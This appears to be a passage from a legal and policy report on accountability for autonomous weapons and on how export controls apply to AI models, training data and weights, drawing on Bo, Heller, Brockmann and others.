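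Recklessness is likely to be the hardest case, because anyone who has seen a weapon's test results knows that it makes some errors. Knowing that the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time is less specific than knowing that it confuses tractors with tanks and that the harvest has begun. Neither treaty defines how specific the knowledge must be, so a court would have to decide. Bo and colleagues point out that no single user can know everything about a complex weapon, and that users may normally assume others did their jobs in good faith. They also report a suggestion that legal reviews could help prosecutors. If a review leads to a manual that confines the munition to areas without farm traffic, ignoring the manual would be evidence of the user's state of mind.

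Some countries make certain negligent war crimes punishable under national law, and others deal with negligence through military discipline. But negligence may be difficult to prove, because people tend to trust automated systems and a poorly designed interface can hide the risk from them. The line between negligence and accident depends on what testing and training should have revealed, and it can move during a war. For example, once an army has learned why its software hit a tractor, the next user who sends the same software over farmland can hardly call a similar strike unforeseeable.

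### Commanders and developers

Because intent is so hard to prove, some lawyers have turned to command responsibility. This doctrine makes commanders criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard comes close to negligence. Some scholars argue that it could cover a commander who knew of an update that would make a weapon more accurate and did not install it.

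The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, so it fits autonomous weapons badly. A weapon has no intent, and nobody can discipline it. A few scholars think a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles the one with a soldier. Others reply that only a human subordinate can commit an offence, which is more consistent with the UN group's principle against treating such weapons as if they were human.

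The commander must also have effective control. Commanders control soldiers through orders and discipline, but their control over a weapon would depend on programming, supervision and the ability to intervene. On one strict view, the commander must monitor the weapon constantly in real time and be able to abort the mission, which is impossible once the radio link is cut.

Command responsibility still applies if a soldier deliberately uses the munition against farmers and the commander lets it happen. In the negligent version of the tractor case, the soldier has committed no war crime, so the commander has nothing to answer for under this doctrine. The lower mental standard therefore does little to assign responsibility for the unintended deaths that prompted lawyers to look to it.

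Developers make many of the choices that decide what a weapon will hit, and the most likely charge against them is aiding a war crime. A prosecutor would first have to find the responsible person among teams of programmers, designers and data labellers, perhaps at several companies, and then show that this person's work had a substantial effect on the crime. Work that developers finished before the war may lack the required connection to an armed conflict. An engineer who retrains a target-recognition model during the fighting has a closer connection, but the prosecutor must still prove that the engineer knew the work would assist a crime. The Rome Statute also requires that the engineer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Lawyers disagree about what this adds to the requirement of knowledge, but an engineer who wanted the software to find tanks would be hard to convict. The prosecutor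 must also prove that a war crime took place, which depends on the user's state of mind.

### Reconstructing what happened

States must investigate suspected war crimes, but the law does not prescribe a method. Some armed forces assess the effects of every strike, while others open safety, administrative or criminal investigations when someone reports a problem. Bo and colleagues cite critics who say that military investigators favour military sources over civilian ones and too readily describe civilian deaths as regrettable accidents.

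Autonomous weapons could make investigations harder or easier. Investigators may be unable to find out why a weapon treated a tractor as a tank, because machine learning is opaque. But the weapon can keep detailed digital logs. The United States and the United Kingdom have argued that automatic records could help investigators.

A log might record when the user launched the munition, which software version it carried and how it classified the tractor, but not why it made that classification. Investigators probably need the reason to tell a design defect from a freak event, but they may not need it to judge the user. The manual's contents and any warnings the user had received will often matter more for that, and ordinary records can show both. Logs also help outside investigators only if the state that used the weapon agrees to share them.

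Bo and colleagues want states to give more weight to administrative and safety investigations, because a violation may result from many people's small failures, which a search for one guilty person would miss. They also argue that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing conduct back to people would likely be incompatible with IHL, and that states should not deploy it. This conclusion is their own, and it follows reasonably from the duty to investigate and punish violations. It would be difficult to apply without deciding how opaque a weapon can be, which the study leaves to further work by states.

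### Whether the gap is new

Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that they create an "accountability gap", in which civilians die in what looks like a war crime but no one is criminally responsible. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller challenged this argument in a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. He pointed out that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, gaps due to autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist". He expects them to be smaller, because machines should misidentify fewer targets than people, who are subject to fear, anger and cognitive bias.

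Marta Bo answered him in the same journal in 2025 with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems). She concedes that an accountability gap already exists and that human judgement is limited, but she denies that anyone should accept the gap as inevitable. She argues that much of it comes from choices, including laws that focus on intended harm and a lack of political will to address unintended harm.

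Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Test results do not reliably predict a weapon's accuracy in war, and there are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare them with. Armed forces also increasingly combine people and software, so errors often involve both. She cites a report by the magazine *+972* in which a source said that personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, before authorising a bombing. If the target was a civilian, it makes little sense to classify the mistake as either human or mechanical.

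Without statistics, Heller cannot show that autonomous weapons will leave fewer deaths unpunished, nor can Bo show that they will leave more. Bo's stronger point is that joint errors may lead courts to blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying, and military operators could face the same treatment. Bo expects criminal law to focus increasingly on foreseeable risks and failures to supervise, but when she wrote, no one had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system.

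Most of the legal doubts are older than the technology. As Bo and colleagues said repeatedly in 2022, lawyers were arguing about recklessness and omissions long before anyone had to apply them to software. Many of the same questions arise when an artillery officer fires at a village on poor information. Autonomy adds more people to the decision and can make the cause of an error impossible to determine. It also allows one fault to recur in every weapon that runs the same model, whereas one soldier's misidentification of a vehicle need not lead others to make the same mistake. Heller's comparison is a fair test of criminal law, but it leaves out state responsibility, which does not depend on finding one guilty individual. However, a government has to be willing to press a claim against the responsible state.

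### Companies in the line of fire

In SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (October 2026), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo ask when companies can lose their protection under the law of war and when, if ever, they can be held accountable for violations. Armies have relied on private suppliers for centuries, but Bruun and Bo raise these questions because AI products may need constant monitoring and updates while forces are using them. Some militaries may also lack the expertise to run the systems without the supplier's advice.

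The first question became urgent earlier in 2026, when Iran struck data centres run by the US company Amazon Web Services in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The centres provided a wide range of civilian services. Like a bridge or a truck, a data centre becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) notes that a commercial data centre is not obviously military but can qualify through its use or purpose. *Clouds of war*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, similarly says that a centre serving both civilian and military purposes may be a legitimate target.

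American ownership alone would not satisfy this rule. Whether Iran's strikes satisfied it depends on what the servers were doing for armed forces at the time, or would have done later. Even if the data centres qualified as military targets, Iran still had to take precautions and weigh the harm to civilians, which could include the effects of losing essential online services. Governments can reduce that harm in advance. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

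A company's engineers are normally civilians, so their protection from attack depends on whether their work amounts to direct participation in hostilities. States and scholars disagree about which activities count. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model for an attack already under way is much closer to direct participation than one who maintains a general cloud service that the army uses. If militaries come to depend on suppliers' advice during operations, more civilian staff could come close to participating directly, perhaps without knowing it.

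Holding a company accountable is much harder than establishing that its property is a lawful target. A data centre can become a military objective through its use, whatever its owner intended. But the ICC can try only natural persons, so its prosecutor would have to charge an executive or engineer and would face the same problems in proving knowledge and purpose as with any developer. If the company acted under a state's direction or control, the state may be responsible for the company's conduct. National corporate liability laws offer another route, which Bo and colleagues left out of their 2022 study but thought deserved separate attention.

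## When export controls apply to AI

Export controls let governments stop missiles, machine tools and some software from leaving the country, before they reach the people who would use them. Kolja Brockmann explained how the controls apply to AI in a 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI. He wrote it for a project on the militarisation of technology, which the campaign group Privacy International leads.

### Lists, licences and regimes

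Governments that control exports keep lists of items that need a licence to be sent abroad. One list covers military items, and another covers dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The entries give technical specifications, so one laser may need a licence while a weaker model does not. Exporters check whether their product matches an entry, a step called classification. If it does, they apply for a licence and declare the buyer and the purpose. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3 per cent of all goods the EU sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

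Four groups of states, known as regimes, agree on most of what goes on the lists. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons, another regime with missiles, and a third with nuclear supplies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, matters most for military AI. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China or Israel.

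Each member of a regime writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides each licence application itself, so two governments can start from the same entry and reach different decisions. In its control list, the UK government (2025) marks entries that come from a regime with a code letter, such as W for Wassenaar. Much of Brockmann's earlier work concerns these regimes. SIPRI published his argument for more dialogue and coordination between them in 2019, and his report on the Australia Group's fortieth year in June 2025.

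Control lists cannot cover every item, so governments also use catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. Brockmann names two triggers: use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. *The Militarization of Technology*, a November 2025 SIPRI paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, adds that Wassenaar encourages its members to include regional embargoes in the second trigger. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* counts 14 UN and 22 EU embargoes in force during 2025. Most of the world's armies are under neither kind of embargo, so the military-use trigger does not affect ordinary military sales to them.

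### The two tests

An AI model, or the algorithm and data behind it, can fall under the controls as "software" or as "technology", and the test differs.

Governments control the export of software if a control list describes it by its technical parameters, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for the "development, production or use" of a controlled item. Software that gives a missile a particular function would be an example of the second case. The Wassenaar munitions list has a separate entry for military software, ML21.

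The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This information can be technical data or technical assistance, and the munitions list covers it under entry ML22. Controls apply only if the information is "required" for "achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a controlled item. Examples of technical data in the definition include blueprints, plans, diagrams, formulae and "models". Brockmann thinks the definition could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained AI models.

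So the software test depends mainly on what the program is for, and the technology test depends on how much the information contributes. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research generally need no licence, and neither does software that is in the public domain or sold at retail without restrictions. States differ in how strictly they apply "specially designed", and exporters often cannot tell in advance which reading their own government will take.

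### From a learning algorithm to a missile seeker

Brockmann suggests looking for clues at each stage of building a model, from setting its goals and preparing the data to choosing the learning method and training. A hypothetical weapon shows where the tests are clear and where they are not, though he does not work through one himself. Suppose a company is making the seeker, the part that finds the target, for a missile on the munitions list. It downloads an open-source learning algorithm, pays a contractor to label photographs of military vehicles, and trains a recognition model on them.

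The algorithm needs no licence. It is in the public domain, and Brockmann says that basic algorithms have so many uses that they would usually fail the "required" test even if the finished model were controlled. That could change if the company rewrote the algorithm to run on the seeker's own processor and did not publish the new version, because the software would then be "modified" for a controlled item and no longer in the public domain.

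The labelled data set is harder to classify. A photograph of a tank does not enable anything by itself, and the company may have found thousands of them online. But someone chose these images for what the seeker must recognise, perhaps at the angles and distances from which a missile approaches, and marked the features that matter. Brockmann treats this growing "intentionality" as evidence of the data's purpose. A data set made to order for a seeker probably counts as required technology. The exporter could reply that this one was not required because another set of tank pictures would have worked as well. The definitions do not specify how replaceable information can be before it stops being "required", and two licensing offices might well disagree. The exporter's argument is stronger if the contractor also sells the data set to companies that count vehicles in satellite images.

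The trained model is the clearest case for control. Its weights, the numerical settings that training produces, contain what the seeker needs to tell a tank from a lorry. An official could treat the model as software specially designed for the missile or as technology required for its function, and would probably ask for a licence either way. Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes such cases easier to decide. It is less clear whether controls apply if the company later removes the missile-specific code and sells the same weights as a general vehicle detector, because the tests do not define how long a product keeps its original purpose.

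An off-the-shelf facial recognition model usually meets neither test. Wassenaar has no entry for facial recognition, and a developer who built the model to unlock phones or check tickets did not specially design it for a weapon. But armed forces use such products. According to Bromley and Maletta, the US military reportedly signed a contract with RealNetworks in 2023 to adapt its SAFR software for a small autonomous drone used in special operations. Software adapted in this way could count as "modified" for a military item. If the customer buys the standard product and adapts it, the original seller has exported ordinary commercial software. The seller would then need a licence only if a catch-all control applied, for instance because the buyer was an army under embargo.

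Another EU catch-all control applies to unlisted cybersurveillance items that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war. It covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, and EU guidelines exclude surveillance cameras. It would therefore usually not cover a system that matches faces in camera footage, but it might cover one that uses data extracted from telecommunications networks.

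### Exports by email

Customs officers inspect physical goods, so they will not see the seeker model leave the country. The contractor might email the labels to a foreign office, or an engineer might give a colleague abroad a password to the server. These are intangible transfers, and almost every export of an algorithm, data set or model takes this form. To prove a violation, investigators need audits and digital forensics, which poorer states may lack. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

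Cloud services make it unclear when an export happens. A customer may use a facial recognition model over the internet without downloading it. Bromley and Maletta report that states disagree about which act needs a licence: uploading the software, giving someone access to it or downloading it. A company could therefore serve the same foreign customer from two countries and need a licence in only one.

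Brockmann was studying intangible transfers before he examined them in relation to AI. His 2018 SIPRI report with R. Kelley covered them alongside additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. The two subjects are related because a digital design file can cross a border more easily than the part it describes.

More recently, Brockmann has looked at how AI could help the authorities. In *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, Brockmann and Héau (2025) propose that a licensing office train a language model on past applications and use it for a first check of how an exporter has classified an item. An official would still make the decision. In their most concrete example, a South Korean nuclear control institute uses an AI system for the initial classification of large numbers of items for nuclear plants. Few other licensing authorities have announced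 anything similar. Security rules limit what such a tool can connect to, and the law may forbid training it on confidential applications. Smugglers could also use AI to find descriptions that get past the checks.

The proposal addresses a real shortage, since most licensing offices have not grown as fast as their workload. It would probably help less with AI exports than with laboratory equipment. An office can compare a fermenter's specifications with the control list, but the status of a data set often depends on why someone made it, and there are few past decisions on such cases for a tool to learn from.

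### What a supplier state owes

Classification determines only whether an exporter must ask the government for permission. Other rules limit when the government may grant it. Bo and colleagues covered these rules briefly in 2022, when they asked whether a state could be responsible for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous weapon it had transferred to another state.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is the most specific of these rules. A party must refuse a transfer if it knows that the recipient will use the weapons to commit war crimes. Otherwise it must assess the risk that the weapons will be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of the law of war. The treaty had 118 parties by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026), but some of the main suppliers and buyers have not joined. It applies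 to categories of conventional arms, their ammunition and certain parts, and does not mention software. It plainly covers a missile with the recognition model inside, but may not cover the model if it is sold separately.

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions also binds states outside the Arms Trade Treaty, but lawyers disagree about whether its duty to ensure respect for the law of war extends to the conduct of other states. On the broader reading, a state must not assist other states' violations and must take reasonable steps to prevent them. A government that supplied autonomous weapons knowing that the buyer would use them unlawfully could then be responsible regardless of its intentions. How much a state must do depends on how serious the breach is, what means are reasonably available to it and how much influence it has over those responsible.

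That last factor could matter a great deal for suppliers of AI. A state that sold rifles ten years ago has little influence over how the buyer uses them. But if the buyer of an autonomous weapon depends on the supplier for new versions of its recognition model, the supplier's government can stop the updates. On the broad reading, it may have to do so once it learns of unlawful strikes.

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, part of the general law of state responsibility, also makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act. According to the Commission's commentary, the rule applies only if the supplier intended to facilitate the violation. Others think it is enough that the supplier knew the circumstances and that the weapons contributed materially. If intent is necessary, the rule will hardly ever apply to an arms sale, because governments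 usually sell arms for money or to support an ally and very rarely to bring about a war crime. Bo and colleagues do not choose between these readings, but ask states to explain their own and suggest starting with scenarios of weapons transfers.

### Which uses to refuse

All these duties depend on predicting what a particular buyer will do. Licensing officials have firmer guidance on weapons of mass destruction, because treaties and export control regimes specify which end uses to refuse. Brockmann points out that nothing comparable exists for military AI. After years of discussion, states have not agreed which uses are dangerous enough for especially strict control and which they should treat like any other dual-use export. An official deciding whether to license the export of a target-recognition model to a friendly army with a good record has no common rule on whether the weapon it will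 guide is acceptable. The UN talks could produce such a rule if they end in a ban on certain autonomous weapons.

Brockmann makes four proposals:

- States could declare which end uses of AI should trigger controls, and which deserve particular restriction, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.
- They could publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models count as "required" technology or "specially designed or modified" software.
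- Wassenaar or the EU could add list entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, for example facial recognition, with parameters that make it easier to classify the related data and models.
- States could extend military end-use controls to high-risk destinations and end users beyond those under embargo.

The guidance looks easiest to achieve, since a government can publish its own interpretation without anyone else's consent. It would also help with the seeker data set, where the exporter's main problem is not knowing how officials interpret one word. A declaration on end uses is harder for governments that don't want to limit their choices on autonomous weapons.

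Proposals to add items to control lists meet the objection that they would disrupt civilian trade, and the history of facial recognition suggests that this objection usually prevails. Wassenaar's own guidelines advise against listing materials and components in general commercial use. The European Commission once proposed including "biometrics" in the EU's definition of cybersurveillance, but industry and member states worried about the effect on European companies, and the final regulation of 2021 left the word out. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed controls on facial recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. Writing in November 2025, Bromley and Maletta found no evidence that the department had adopted them.

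Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover every widely useful model without seriously harming AI development. That objection has less force against his fourth proposal, end-use controls, which would apply to the sale of a face-matching product to a risky army or police force but not to a bank. These controls burden sellers, who must find out who their customers are, and they fail if the customer lies.

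Open models are a more serious difficulty. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the public-domain exemption generally applies, and a licence requirement could not recover the copies. For now, the controls can still cover the private data and additional training that turn a general model into a seeker, but arms makers may come to need less of both. If a free model could pick out tanks in poor light without special training, an arms maker would need to import very little that meets either test, and governments would have to rely more on controlling missiles, sensors and chips.

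Bromley and Maletta recommend human rights due diligence for exports the controls miss. Under UN and OECD guidelines, companies should look for harm their products might cause and act to prevent it, whether or not they need a licence. The guidelines are not binding, though some countries have written parts of them into law. Arms manufacturers have argued that the state that grants a licence is ultimately responsible for assessing these risks. That argument does not apply to an unlisted facial recognition model, because no official has assessed its risks.

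### The lists in late 2026

Any new Wassenaar entry needs the consent of all 42 members, and Russia has blocked several since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members cannot easily remove Russia. According to an analysis quoted in the trade journal WorldECR (2024), Russia would not vote for its own expulsion, and it values membership for the status it brings and as a way to protect its interests.

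The arrangement's members still make small changes to its control lists. At the December 2025 meeting, they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists no changes that concern AI models or training data. The next meeting is due in Vienna in December 2026.

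Some governments have stopped waiting and acted without Russia. France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other EU members have put certain emerging technologies on national control lists, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that another member may then require a licence for the same items. In November 2025, more than seven years after Brockmann and Kelley's report on 3D printing, the EU for the first time added items to its common list that no international regime had agreed to control, including quantum computers, semiconductor technology and some 3D printing equipment.

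The latest EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. It adds chipmaking equipment, some advanced computing chips and 3D printers for explosives and propellants, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by the trade software company AEB, also mentions certain information security libraries, but no entry for AI models. The EU can now add items without Russia's agreement, so the Russian veto no longer explains why facial recognition is missing from its list. To add it, member states would have to agree on where to draw the line between a surveillance system and a phone that recognises its owner, which they declined to do in 2021.
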